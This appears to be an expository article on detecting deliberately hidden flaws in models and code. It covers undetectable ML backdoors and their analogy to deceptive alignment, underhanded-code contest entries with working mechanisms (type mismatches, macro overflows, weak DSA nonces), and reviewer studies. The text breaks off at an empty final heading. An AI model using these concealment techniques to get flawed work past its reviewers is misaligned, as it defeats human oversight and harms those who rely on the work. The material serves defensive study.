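# Detecting deliberately hidden flaws in the work of an adversarial generator

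## What a hidden flaw is and why testing misses it

A hidden flaw is a defect that the producer of a program or trained model deliberately inserts and designs to pass the recipient's checks. Finding such flaws is an old problem in computer security, and it became a problem in machine learning once people began to buy and download models that others had trained. It arises whenever someone relies on work they did not do and cannot easily redo, as when a company accepts patches from strangers, a hospital installs somebody else's diagnostic model, or a developer merges code that an AI system wrote.

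The generator is the person, organisation or AI system that produces the work. The artifact is what the generator hands over, and the checker decides whether to accept it. A generator is adversarial if it tries to get a flawed artifact accepted. The hard case is an adversarial generator that also knows how the checker works.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside provider to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income and address and the amount requested, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank measures how often the classifier is right on labelled applications that the provider has never seen, which is a good test of accuracy. If the bank tries 10,000 applications and sees no gross misbehaviour, it can be about 95% confident that such misbehaviour affects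 fewer than 3 in 10,000 applications of the same kind. But the bank learns almost nothing about how the classifier handles an application that someone has carefully designed.

The provider can exploit that gap by building the classifier so that a slight change to any application, say to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It then sells customers the knowledge of which digits to change. Such a flaw is called a backdoor, and it makes the artifact misbehave on inputs that its planter can choose or recognise. The altered application is a trigger, and the backdoor key is the secret that lets its holder turn an ordinary application into a trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a language model whose trigger is a secret password. The talk uses backdoor detection as a stand-in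 for the problem of detecting a model that might behave well throughout training but not afterwards. In both cases, the bad model behaves like an ordinary one on the usual inputs.

### Accidental and deliberate flaws

Most software defects are accidents. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, documented 50 actual security flaws and proposed a scheme for classifying them. Part of the scheme, which *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* summarises, classifies flaws by how they got into the system. Flaws are either inadvertent or intentional, and intentional flaws are either malicious insertions, which include hidden flaws, or unwelcome consequences of features the designers wanted.

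For a checker, accidental and deliberate flaws differ mainly in where they occur. Accidental flaws arise without regard to the tests, and many lie on paths that ordinary tests exercise, so testing finds them. An adversary who has read the test plan, or can guess it, puts a flaw where the tests don't reach. A checker's good record against accidental flaws is therefore weak evidence that it will catch deliberate ones.

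Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes this contrast as one between "Murphy's computer", on which things go wrong at random, and "Satan's computer", on which an intelligent opponent makes them go wrong as badly as possible. The second name comes from Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer*, which likens the designer's task to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". The opponent in that paper alters messages between honest parties on a network, while an adversarial generator is in a stronger position because it wrote the program.

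One of their cases shows how little space a serious flaw needs. In 1982 Denning and Sacco proposed a three-message protocol for two parties to share an encryption key. Abadi noticed only in 1994 that the recipient could take the sender's signed message, encrypt it again for a third party, and impersonate the sender until the timestamp expired. The mistake was accidental, and it went unnoticed for twelve years in a published text of three lines. Someone planting a flaw deliberately would usually have far more than three lines to work with.

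### One correct answer and all possible inputs

Still, checking work is often much easier than producing it. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes only 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box. A dishonest solver cannot pass off a wrong grid, because any error is visible on the page. People dispute how far this extends beyond puzzles, but it holds for a single answer with clear rules.

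The claim that a grid is correct concerns one object, but the claim that no input makes a program misbehave concerns every input the program could receive. If a loan application fitted into 64 bits, the space of eight typed characters, there would be about 1.8 × 10^19 different applications, and real ones are longer. One bad input refutes the claim about the program, but testing can establish it only by trying every possible input. The adversarial generator already knows a bad input and only needs to keep it secret.

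No algorithm can reliably detect hidden flaws in all programs. This follows from Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, which concerns yes-or-no questions about what a program does, as opposed to what its text looks like. The theorem states that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is always the same. To see roughly why, for any program P, we can write a version of the loan program that first runs P to the end and then approves a fraudulent loan. This version approves the loan exactly when P eventually stops, so we could use a perfect fraud detector to determine whether any program stops. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in all cases.

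The theorem rules out only a single procedure that is right about all programs. A checker can still prove that a particular program is safe. A tool can also err on one side only, rejecting every program that misbehaves along with some that are fine. This may be quite acceptable for a bank, which has no duty to take every program it is sent and can ask the supplier to rewrite a program until the tool can handle it. The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that reads inputs of a fixed length and always finishes, because the bank could in principle try every input, although doing so would take too much computation in practice.

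### Rare triggers and repeated attempts

If a random test hits the trigger with probability ε, then m independent tests hit it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is close to mε when mε is small. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026, preprint) works this out for a trigger that one test in a thousand hits. The first hit takes 1,000 tests on average. Running 2,996 tests gives a 95% chance of at least one hit, and 4,606 gives 99%, so a generator is unlikely to get a trigger this common past a thorough tester.

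The generator chooses ε, the probability that a random input triggers the flaw. In the simplest construction that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, an input activates the backdoor only if it meets n yes-or-no conditions that match a secret pattern, which a random input does with probability 2^-n. With 64 conditions, that probability is about 5.4 × 10^-20, so a billion random tests have roughly a 5 in 10^11 chance of finding the trigger. At a billion tests a second, the expected wait for a hit is about 585 years. Each further condition doubles the wait and takes the generator almost no extra work.

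Choosing tests cleverly does not help by itself. Srivastava considers a checker that uses all earlier answers to pick each test, against a set of triggers drawn at random. Until the checker finds a trigger, the earlier answers do not help it decide where to look, and its chance of finding one in m tests is at most mε. This bound, unlike the exact formula above, does not require independent tests. A checker can do better only if it has information about where the trigger lies, and outputs on ordinary inputs do not contain any.

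A trigger that is rare in testing can still be common in use. In one of Srivastava's examples, which involves no malice, a self-driving car's test data contain little snow, but its owner drives in snow on nearly every trip. Let ε be the frequency of triggers in testing, δ their frequency in use, and L the extra harm a triggered input does, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that a checker which sees only m random test results must, in the worse of two cases (a safe model and an unsafe one), misjudge the risk in use by at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m on average. If ε is 2^-64 and m is a billion, the last factor is almost exactly 1, so the tests barely lower this minimum error. With a backdoor, whoever holds the key can raise the frequency of triggers at will, from 2^-64 in testing to 1 in use.

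Repeated attempts also favour the generator. Suppose a checker catches 95% of flawed artifacts and a generator prepares 50 flawed variants. If the verdicts are independent, the checker catches all 50 with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 92%. With just 14 variants, the generator already has a better than even chance of getting one through. To hold that chance to 1% over 50 attempts, the checker could miss only about 1 in 5,000 flawed artifacts.

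Treating the verdicts as independent is an idealisation, however, and the generator's true chance may be higher or lower than the calculation gives. Fifty variants of one trick resemble each other, so a checker that can detect the trick may reject them all. If the verdicts always agreed, the generator's chance would stay at 5% however many variants it made. But a generator that sees which variants fail can adjust the next ones towards what the checker misses. The 5% is also suspect if it comes from a trial on a fixed collection of flaws, because an adversary picks its flaws with this particular checker in mind. Finally, the calculation assumes that rejection has no consequences for the generator, which is true if it can try its variants in private on its own copy of the checker, but not if it is a contractor whom the bank dismisses after the first bad delivery.

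### What the checker can see and compute

A checker can miss a hidden flaw, or it can raise a false alarm by rejecting an honest artifact. Neither error rate means much alone, since a checker that rejects everything misses nothing. Suppose one artifact in a thousand has a hidden flaw and both error rates are 5%. Among 100,000 artifacts, the checker flags 95 of the 100 flawed ones and 4,995 of the honest ones, so about one alarm in 54 is real, and somebody has to investigate them all. A fairer measure is the share of flawed artifacts flagged minus the share of honest ones flagged. It is 0.9 in this example and zero for a checker that flags artifacts at random, at whatever rate. Srivastava uses the same difference to grade probes, which read a model's internals to flag single inputs.

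How well a checker can score depends on what it can see. With black-box access, it can only run the artifact on inputs. With white-box access, it sees the whole artifact, which means the source code of a program or the architecture and every weight of a model. Security papers often use these terms for what an attacker can see, but here they describe what the checker can see. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a third, weaker kind of access, in which the checker learns only averages over the data, such as the error rate. A bank that asks only for an accuracy figure has this kind of access. The kind of access alone can decide whether the checker finds a flaw. Random testing would take centuries to hit the trigger with 64 conditions, but a checker with white-box access can find it, because in that simple construction the backdoor is visible in the network's structure.

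Computing time also limits what a checker can find. With unlimited time, a checker could run a classifier on every possible input and record every output. Claims that a backdoor is undetectable therefore usually concern a checker with bounded computation. Cryptographers state the bound in terms of a security parameter n, which one can think of as the length of the key. The checker may make random choices and take any number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

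The definition that goes with this bound is computational indistinguishability. Training involves randomness, so an honest provider might deliver any of a whole range of models, each with some probability, and a dishonest provider likewise. The comparison is between these two distributions and not between two particular models. Let A be any checking algorithm within the bound, with output 1 for "flawed". The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such A, the difference

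|Pr[A outputs 1 on an honest model] − Pr[A outputs 1 on a backdoored model]|

is negligible. "Negligible" has an exact meaning here: as n grows, the difference eventually falls below 1/n, below 1/n², and below 1 over any other fixed power of n, as 2^-n does. Apart from the sign, this is the measure from the example of the two error rates, detections minus false alarms. A backdoor that meets the definition holds every feasible checker to practically the score of a coin toss.

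If honest training gives an accurate classifier, the backdoored classifier must be accurate too, or a simple accuracy test would tell the two apart. Triggers must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary applications. A competent adversary would give the bank a classifier that does well on held-out data, so good results there don't rule out a backdoor.

Statistical undetectability is a stricter standard, which requires the two distributions to be nearly identical, so that even unlimited computation barely helps to tell them apart. Computational undetectability rests on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, which nobody has proved for the problems in use. It also describes only what happens as n grows, so a bank cannot tell from it alone how long a key must be to defeat the computers the bank owns. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist under hardness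 assumptions of this kind, which are standard in cryptography.

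## How malicious behaviour is hidden in readable source code

A checker who can read a program's source code may spot a flaw that tests miss, so an adversarial generator has to get the flaw past both. It could write code too tangled to follow, but the checker can reject such code for that reason alone. Underhanded code is readable and looks innocent but misbehaves, and if somebody finds the flaw, it looks like an honest mistake.

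### The contests and their rules

Most public examples of underhanded code come from programming contests. Wheeler (2020) surveyed these contests for the Institute for Defense Analyses in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*. The earliest he found was the Obfuscated V Contest, which Daniel Horn organised around the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants wrote a program that appeared to count votes for Kerry, Bush and Nader correctly but favoured one candidate, either always or only on election day, 2 November. Programs that cheated only on election day had to pass a trial run on 1 November, so the trial could not expose them. Horn offered a bonus for getting the total number of votes right, because a result that is off by only a few percent attracts less suspicion.

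Scott Craver of Binghamton University started the Underhanded C Contest the following year. On its website, he recalls how impressed he was that even a program that only counts characters could fail on one chosen day and so go undetected in testing. The contest ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Each year had a new task and a particular misbehaviour to hide in it.

*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) sets out the scoring rules. Short, readable code earned more points because it is harder to hide a flaw there. Entries also earned more if the flaw could pass for an innocent programming error once discovered, or if it stayed inconspicuous under syntax colouring, which code editors use to show comments, text and numbers in different colours. The trigger had to be easy to bring about on purpose but unlikely to occur by accident. A visual trick, such as a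 letter l in place of the digit 1, counted for as much as an obscure technical one. Craver also rewarded spite, such as hiding the flaw inside an error-checking routine. Entrants put their explanations in a separate file so that the judges could first read the code without hints.

These rules are nearly the reverse of those of the International Obfuscated C Code Contest (IOCCC), whose entrants try to write the most obscure C program they can. Readers baffled by an IOCCC program know that they don't understand it, while readers of a good underhanded program mistakenly think they do.

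The points for an innocent-looking bug reward plausible deniability, which helps a generator in practice. If a rejected flaw looks like carelessness, the checker returns the code for correction, and the generator can try another variant with little penalty.

One runner-up in the 2009 contest imitated a poor programmer. *2009 Winners!* (Craver, 2013) describes that year's task, which was to write a program for airline luggage records that loses a record when an employee types the right comment. The entrant, RHays, wrote a text comparison with the character "0" where the code for the end of a text should be, so a comment that begins with a zero can make its record disappear. The comparison also contains unnecessary terms. They form a repetitive pattern in which the wrong character is easy to overlook, and they look amateurish enough to make the bug seem like a beginner's mistake. Another entry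 let the employee tamper with the records by typing database commands as a comment. Craver considered this deniable for the programmer but not for the employee, since the comment would look like an attack.

Other organisers adopted the format, and Wheeler lists several of their contests. The Underhanded Crypto Contest covered cryptography and ran from 2014 to 2018. The JavaScript Misdirection Contest of 2015 drew 34 valid entries. The first Underhanded Solidity Coding Contest, in 2017, covered smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. The developers of the Solidity language used the entries to improve their tools. Organisers announced a contest for the Rust language in 2016 but never posted any entries, so it gives no evidence on whether Rust is harder to abuse.

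### The faked warhead of 2015

The 2015 contest set a problem from arms control. Two countries agree to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors have to confirm that each warhead contains real fissile material such as plutonium. A gamma-ray spectrum would show this but would also reveal secrets of the weapon's design, so the countries agree on a program that compares the spectrum with a reference and outputs only yes or no. Entrants had to write a comparison that worked in general but accepted a fake under conditions the host country could arrange.

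The winner was Linus Åkesson, who in *Faking Fissile Material* (2016) invites readers to look for the flaw in his 66 lines of code before they open his explanation. A spectrum reaches the program as an array of counts, one for each energy band, or bin. The program first checks that the test object's total count is high enough relative to the reference. It then smooths both spectra, brings out their peaks, and compares the resulting arrays a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

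cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the values in the two arrays are in exactly the same proportions, and the program returns yes if the cosine reaches a set threshold. This is a standard way to compare spectra, and the code for it is correct.

The flaw is in the type name `float_t`, which sets how many bytes each number in the arrays takes up. Åkesson's own header file defines it as an 8-byte number, and the file with the main function includes that header. The file that computes the cosine includes the standard mathematics header instead, where `float_t` usually means a 4-byte number. A C compiler processes each file separately, so it never compares the two definitions. The main function passes arrays of 8-byte numbers, and the cosine function reads them as 4-byte numbers.

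The cosine function reads each 8-byte number in the array as a pair of 4-byte numbers, which has two effects. First, it reads only one 4-byte number per bin, so it gets only halfway through the array. Second, the values change. For a whole number below about a million, all the significant digits fit in the upper half, so the lower half reads as zero. The upper half reads as a much compressed version of the original. An 8-byte number has 11 bits for its exponent, the power of two that sets its size, and a 4-byte number has only 8. The misreading cuts the last three bits off the exponent, which in effect divides it by eight. Åkesson explains that this is roughly an eighth root. It turns 10 into 2.56, 100 into 3.39 and 1,000 into 4.48.

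An example with four bins, without the smoothing, shows what the comparison then computes. The genuine warhead has its main peak in bin 1. The fake has only 1% of that peak, but a decoy in bin 4 raises its total count to 1,120, the same as the genuine warhead's.

| | Reference | Fake | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 1000, 100, 10, 10 | 10, 100, 10, 1000 | 0.03 |
| Misreading | 0, 4.48, 0, 3.39 | 0, 2.56, 0, 3.39 | 0.96 |

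Åkesson recommends a threshold of 0.6, so the program accepts the fake. The hundredfold difference in bin 1 has shrunk to a factor of about 1.75, and the cosine function stops before it reaches the decoy. The check of the total count does include the decoy, because that check is in the file with the right definition.

Forgery is harder against the full program. Its processing also produces negative numbers, and the misreading preserves their signs, so a fake needs peaks in roughly the right places in the left half of the spectrum. Åkesson tried 1,000 crude forgeries, each with 10% real material, and a large proportion failed. But the host country can pick its best forgery in advance, and one of his examples passed at thresholds up to 0.72.

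Ordinary tests would probably have reassured an inspector. In the documentation for the entry, Åkesson reports a trial with 1,000 pairs of spectra from the same material and 1,000 pairs from different materials, which led him to recommend 0.6. The program works as a detector unless somebody has designed the test object to defeat it. The flaw is also deniable, because the programmer's only visible mistake is leaving out the line that includes the header. With both headers in the same file, the compiler would have reported the conflict.

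### A leap-year check and a row of zeros

The 2014 task was to write code that watches users of a service like Twitter and inadvertently warns them. *2014 Winners* (Craver, 2015) explains the winning entry, by Karen Pease. Pease sets the creation date of a watched user's account to zero and hides the change in code that keeps an audit log.

The trick relies on macros, which are abbreviations that the C compiler expands by pasting in text. A function evaluates its argument once, but a macro can evaluate it each time it appears in the pasted text. C's leap-year test, `__isleap(year)`, looks like a function but is a macro. The year appears three times in its text, to check divisibility by 4, 100 and 400, and the test stops as soon as the answer is clear. Pease puts another macro, `AUDIT`, inside this one. `AUDIT` writes a value to the log and passes the value on. The log has room for exactly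 four values of four bytes each.

1. Before it writes anything, `AUDIT` runs a supposed check for clock errors. The check calls the standard date function `localtime`, which overwrites the date from the previous call. By Craver's account, the year is now 0.
2. Zero is divisible by 4, 100 and 400, so the leap-year test evaluates all three conditions and writes the year to the log three times.
3. The next value, the number of the surveillance request, fills the log. The value after that lands beyond the end, on top of the pointer that keeps track of where to write.
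4. The code appears to log the number `i + 4` at this point. Because `AUDIT` pastes text, it actually copies whatever lies four bytes after `i` in memory, which is the address of the user's record. The pointer now leads into that record, and its usual advance of four bytes takes it to the creation date.
5. The last `AUDIT` call writes a zero there.

Mistaking a macro for a function and calling `localtime` twice are both errors that a C programmer could make innocently. The clock check serves no real purpose, as Craver notes, but it provides an apparent reason for the second call.

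John Meacham's winning entry from 2008 is far simpler. According to the Underhanded C Contest page for that year, entrants had to black out rectangles in an image so that part of the hidden content could still be recovered. Meacham chose an image format that stores each colour value as written digits, and his 55-line program replaces every digit inside the rectangle with a 0. A bright value of 255 becomes 000, 42 becomes 00, and 7 becomes 0. All three display as black, but the file keeps the number of digits in each value, so anyone who opens it as text can tell bright pixels from dark ones. In a scan of black print on white paper, that could be enough to make out the words.

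### What the tricks exploit

The simplest tricks rely on the reader misreading a character. In seven entries to the Obfuscated V Contest, a lower-case l stands where a reader would see the digit 1. On the contest's results page, the five plainest of these scored 3.7 or 4.0 out of 10, while the two winners scored 7.0 and 7.3. Sam Blackburn's winning entry in the 2009 Underhanded C Contest is subtler. It uses a list of milder words to replace curse words in comments on luggage records, but the list is missing a comma. C joins neighbouring pieces of text that have no comma between them, so "damn" gets a nine-character replacement instead of a four-character one. The longer replacement makes the comment overflow into the field that marks the record for deletion. An employee can therefore delete a luggage record by cursing in a comment, and can plausibly claim not to know why it was deleted.

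Comments can also mislead reviewers. Wheeler describes a Python program that uses two slashes, which begin a comment in many other languages but not in Python, so a reviewer who knows more languages is more likely to mistake the code after them for a comment. Some entrants in the JavaScript contest placed a link to a programming help site above odd-looking code. Jaric, who announced the winner, thought this clever and admitted to finding it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. The later Trojan Source attack uses invisible characters to make the text on the screen differ from what the compiler reads.

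Other entrants exploited language rules that readers forget or never learned. Michal Zalewski's winning Obfuscated V entry gives a tenth of the votes to Bush. A macro declares a variable with the same name as an existing one, so the name then refers to the wrong variable. Many entrants in the Solidity contest used this technique, called shadowing, on the language's built-in names. Åkesson took third place in 2008 with a macro that lacks a pair of parentheses. It should give the same number of bytes per pixel for `256 > max` as for the equivalent `max < 256`, but it gives 3 for the first and 6 for the second. The program reads the image at 3 bytes per pixel and writes it at 6, so the output file contains the redacted image followed by the original.

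Malicious behaviour can also be hidden in arithmetic. About a third of the 2015 entries relied on NaN, short for "not a number", the value a computer produces for undefined results such as 0/0. Testing whether NaN is less than a threshold always returns false, so a detector that rejects scores below the threshold and accepts all others will accept NaN. Experienced C programmers notice an unguarded division at once, so the difficulty is producing NaN without one. Philipp Klenze used a formula for the probability of a given count, a natural choice for radiation data. The formula fails when a bin holds 1,686 counts or more, and a host country could reach that number by filling the fake with a short-lived radioactive substance.

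Stephen Dolan exploited rounding instead. His program adds up the squared differences between two spectra and then subtracts the largest one, supposedly to ignore an outlier. If the first difference is large enough, the others are lost to rounding when they are added to it, so the subtraction leaves exactly zero, which indicates a perfect match. Craver thought the trigger was unrealistic because the first bin would need an absurdly high value.

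Many entries combine these methods. Åkesson's fake warhead uses C's treatment of separate files to create the mismatch, and the layout of floating-point numbers to make it useful. Still, Wheeler noticed that many of the tricks build on mistakes that programmers make by accident. Existing tools can catch some of those mistakes, and he had some success with simple countermeasures against the Obfuscated V entries.

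### Flaws that only a specialist would recognise

Wheeler found the winning cryptography entries very different. Entrants to the first Underhanded Crypto Contest had to submit a system that looks secure to experts but has a subtle weakness, according to the rules ianG (2014) forwarded to a mailing list in *Underhanded Crypto*. The contest, organised by Taylor Hornby and Adam Caudill, received 16 entries that year. In *On the Underhanded Crypto Contest*, Caudill (2015) names John Meacham and Gaëtan Leurent as the winners.

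One category of the second contest asked for a change to the encryption program GnuPG that would leak the user's private key. Hornby, in *Second Underhanded Crypto Contest*, describes the winning change, by Joseph Birr-Pixton, which takes advantage of the way GnuPG 1.4 generates nonces for DSA, a method of digital signature. A nonce is a random number that the signer uses only once. To sign a message, the signer picks a nonce k, computes a number r from it, and publishes r together with

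s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q

where h is a number computed from the message, x is the private key and q is a public prime number. Anybody who learns k can rearrange the equation and obtain the key:

x = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod q

If the nonces come from a small enough range, an attacker can try every possible k until one matches a signature, then compute the private key from that signature alone.

A signature with a predictable nonce still passes verification, so tests of normal use don't reveal the flaw. Careful reading may not help much either. The earlier examples mislead the reader about what the code does, and anyone who notices the missing comma in Blackburn's list can see that it is a mistake. But a reviewer could follow exactly how GnuPG picks its nonces and still not know that the method is unsafe. Clearer fonts and compiler warnings don't help a reviewer who lacks this knowledge. Wheeler concludes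 that specialists have to review such code in depth.

The boundary is not sharp, because Klenze's entry also requires knowing when a statistical formula stops being valid. Similar flaws are probably possible wherever a program's correctness depends on theory that most programmers haven't studied.

### What the contests leave open

Contest entrants usually design the whole program, so they can invent a pretext for whatever the trick requires, as Pease did with her clock check. Someone who patches an existing project has to fit the change into code that others wrote, and a reviewer may ask why it is necessary. A patch can still hide a flaw. The GnuPG category required a patch to real software, and Wheeler also recounts a 2003 attempt to subvert the Linux kernel by using a single equals sign, which assigns a value, instead of a double equals sign, which compares two values. In one respect the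 contests were harder than real life, because their rules favoured very short programs, while a large project offers many more places to hide a flaw.

The judges also knew that every entry was malicious, so we cannot infer from their verdicts how often an unsuspecting reviewer would miss such flaws, or how often a suspicious one would raise a false alarm over honest code. The entries do show that someone who knows a short program is malicious can still miss the flaw, or blame the wrong line despite having a hint about the method. Craver spent some time studying a short 2014 entry by Domenico Andriole without finding the bug, which was in a function that the file only describes in a comment. For four Obfuscated V entries, Wheeler found that the published explanation was wrong or misleading, or that the code didn't contain the attack at all. In one of them, the explanation blamed a swap of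 the letter O and the digit 0, which is in the code, but the miscount comes from a misused remainder operator.

The published Underhanded C entries are also a selected group. The contest had over 100 entries in 2008 and over 40 in 2015, but its website mostly covers winners and runners-up. Wheeler asked for the complete set and had not received it when he wrote his survey. By contrast, Horn put every judged Obfuscated V entry online, and the cryptography contest made its full set available. The best-known Underhanded C entries are good evidence of what a skilled programmer can hide in 60 lines, but they don't show how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

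## What human reviewers find when flaws are planted

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers find a flaw by planting one in code and giving the same code to many people. Two such trials, with about 150 participants each, used common mistakes that the researchers had not tried to disguise. The same reviewers would probably find flaws less often if an adversary had hidden them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

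In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines of Java to a program that manages employees' holidays. Each participant received one of two versions at random, neither of which properly checked user input.

One version builds a database query by pasting in the employee number that the user supplies. A user who types `' or '1'='1` instead of a number makes the query's condition true for every employee. This is an SQL injection, a standard example in security textbooks. The other version calculates the price of extra holiday by multiplying the number of days by a rate. It accepts negative numbers, so an employee who "buys" minus five days receives money.

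The participants did not know at first that the study was about security. After they reviewed the code, the researchers told them that it contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found it in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
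| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues conclude that reviewers are seven times more likely to detect the SQL injection. Seven is the odds ratio, calculated from 52 hits and 28 misses against 14 hits and 52 misses. The detection rates differ by a factor of about three.

The researchers attribute the gap to how visible the attack scenario is. Many developers have seen an SQL injection before and recognise the pattern, but they have to think of the negative-number attack themselves. The trial used only one example of each kind, so other differences between the two pieces of code may have contributed. Still, the negative-number flaw takes no security expertise to understand, and two thirds of the reviewers missed it even when they knew that something was wrong. An adversary who has the choice will plant an unfamiliar flaw rather than a textbook one.

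Years of professional experience made no significant difference in the first review. Participants did better if they reviewed code often or usually thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own.

Both versions also contained an ordinary bug in the handling of a boundary case, which 76 of the 146 participants found. Some of those who missed the negative number said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. An adversary might therefore leave a minor bug in the code to distract a suspicious reviewer. The trial only weakly supports this idea, because finding the ordinary bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability.

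A checker can make up for weak reviewers by using more of them. Suppose it draws them at random from people like these participants and has them work separately. Without a warning, each misses the negative number with probability 52/66, so it takes 13 reviewers to reach a 95% chance that at least one finds it. With a warning and a second look, the probability of a miss falls to 45/66 and eight reviewers are enough, though few projects would assign even that many to 145 lines of code.

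### A warning and a checklist

Participants were warned when they looked at the code a second time, and no comparison group looked twice without a warning. Some participants might have found the flaw on a second reading anyway. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Less is More* by randomly assigning 150 developers to four groups before the review began.

All four groups reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which register new users of a website. The code has two planted flaws. If a database command fails, the program logs the whole command, including the user's personal details. It also protects passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now break quickly. One group received no instructions about security. The other three were told to look for security flaws. Of these, one also received a general checklist of 22 items, two of which pointed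 to the planted flaws, and another received a tailored checklist of seven items, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log-file flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

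A single instruction about security tripled the detection rate for MD5 and raised the rate for the log file from almost nothing to nearly half. The checklists produced no significant further improvement, though with groups of about 40, a gain of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. But a seven-item list written by people who knew the flaws is about as good as a checklist can get, and more than half of the reviewers who had it still missed the log file.

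The participants' explanations suggest why. One reviewer with a checklist had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the right line, but the reviewer still has to know what is wrong with it, as with the weak random numbers in the GnuPG contest entry.

The instruction is easy to give and clearly helps a checker, but its side effects are unknown. Every participant in both trials received flawed code, so the results don't show how often a warned reviewer would reject benign code. The trials also don't show how long a warning works. Participants reviewed one change soon after reading the instruction, whereas a maintainer might review thousands of benign patches before a malicious one arrives.

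In both trials, the researchers based the flaws on examples from a public catalogue of software weaknesses and wanted reviewers to have a fair chance of finding them. They didn't shape the surrounding code to distract reviewers or add comments to explain away suspicious lines. The detection rates are therefore better read as a rough upper limit for reviewers like these than as an estimate of how they would do against an adversarial generator.

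### Flaws that students hid from one another

In a 2003 exercise called Hack-a-Vote, about a dozen students in a graduate computer security course at Rice University worked in pairs on a simplified voting machine, a Java program of roughly 2,000 lines. Each pair first played corrupt developers and had two weeks to rig the program without getting caught. The pairs then became auditors and had one week to find the flaws in two other pairs' programs.

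The instructors forbade the auditors from comparing a rigged program with the original. A file-comparison tool would have located the changes immediately. The auditors had only their memory of the original code, which they knew from having rigged it themselves.

Some pairs designed their hacks around how officials might test the machine. One pair added votes for a chosen party only on terminals numbered above two, because they assumed testers would set up at most two terminals. Another pair's hack activated only after voters had cast a certain number of votes. To avoid naming the favoured candidate in the code, this hack used Java to compute a number from a candidate's name and checked whether it matched a stored value.

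Another hack altered how the program counts votes. The program keeps a table of totals and finds a candidate's entry by testing whether two candidates are the same. The students rewrote that test so that it treats two candidates as the same if one name begins with the other. If a Rob and a Robin stood in the same race, one would receive both candidates' votes and the other would disappear from the results. The count would be correct in an election without such a pair of names.

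Other pairs attacked the PINs that give voters access to the machine. One pair seeded the PIN generator with the number of seconds past the hour, which left only 3,600 possible seeds. A voter who knew two PINs issued close together could work out the seed and generate more valid PINs.

Two pairs audited each program. Both pairs found the hack in about two thirds of cases, and at least one pair found it in all but one case, so a single pair missed roughly one hack in six. The hack that both pairs missed was an option that let whoever started a voting terminal cut off its communication with the officials' console. In a few cases, the auditors noticed the altered code but misjudged what it did. For example, they misjudged the change to how names were compared, although a bug in that hack may have made it harder to understand.

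These results are much better than those for the negative number of holidays, even though the student attackers were trying to hide the flaws. But the auditors had several advantages. They knew there was a flaw, they had worked with the original code, and the program was short and well commented. The rules also prevented the attackers from rewriting large parts of it. The auditors were students with other courses to attend, though, and a professional might have found more in the same week.

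Diebold's voting machines ran on more than 50,000 lines of code at the time, 25 times as many as Hack-a-Vote. An employee of the firm that had reviewed Diebold's code estimated a 99.9% chance that a hidden hack in that code would go undetected. That figure is only an opinion, but there is little reason to expect the students to succeed as often with a program that large.

### The Pvote review

Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner made the voting software Pvote as secure and easy to verify as they could, then tested reviewers on a deliberately flawed version. Wagner later turned that version into a public puzzle and described the original review in *The Ka-Ping challenge* (Financial Cryptography, 2013).

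Yee and Wagner added a bug to the finished program. They chose one that would survive the test election officials usually run before an election. In that test, officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Yee and Wagner told the reviewers that there was at least one bug in a marked region of 100 lines. The reviewers could read the rest of the program to understand how the parts worked together. They also had an explanation of the design and an assurance document, which argues in detail that the software is secure.

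Yee and Wagner let the reviewers question them, but told the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. To save time, the pair promised to answer truthfully whenever the reviewers could in principle check the answer mechanically or in an independent source. This covered questions about Python or about what the code does when it runs. They could still lie about, say, why a particular line was there. The rule would also suit a real review of untrusted code, because it lets the checker use the generator's knowledge without relying on its honesty.

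Wagner contrasts this set-up with an obfuscated-code contest, because he and Yee designed Pvote to be secure and added the bug only afterwards. This probably made the reviewers' task easier than it would be against an insider who planned the flaw from the start. The marked region also helped them, since a real reviewer doesn't know which 100 lines to study.

Wagner's puzzle includes neither the solution nor the reviewers' results, so it is useful mainly as a design for such a test. For the public version, he withheld the part of the assurance document that covers the altered file, because it contains the original code and comparing the two would have exposed the bug at once. Like the instructors at Rice, he had to prevent comparison so that reviewers would need to read the code.

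### The Linux change of 2003

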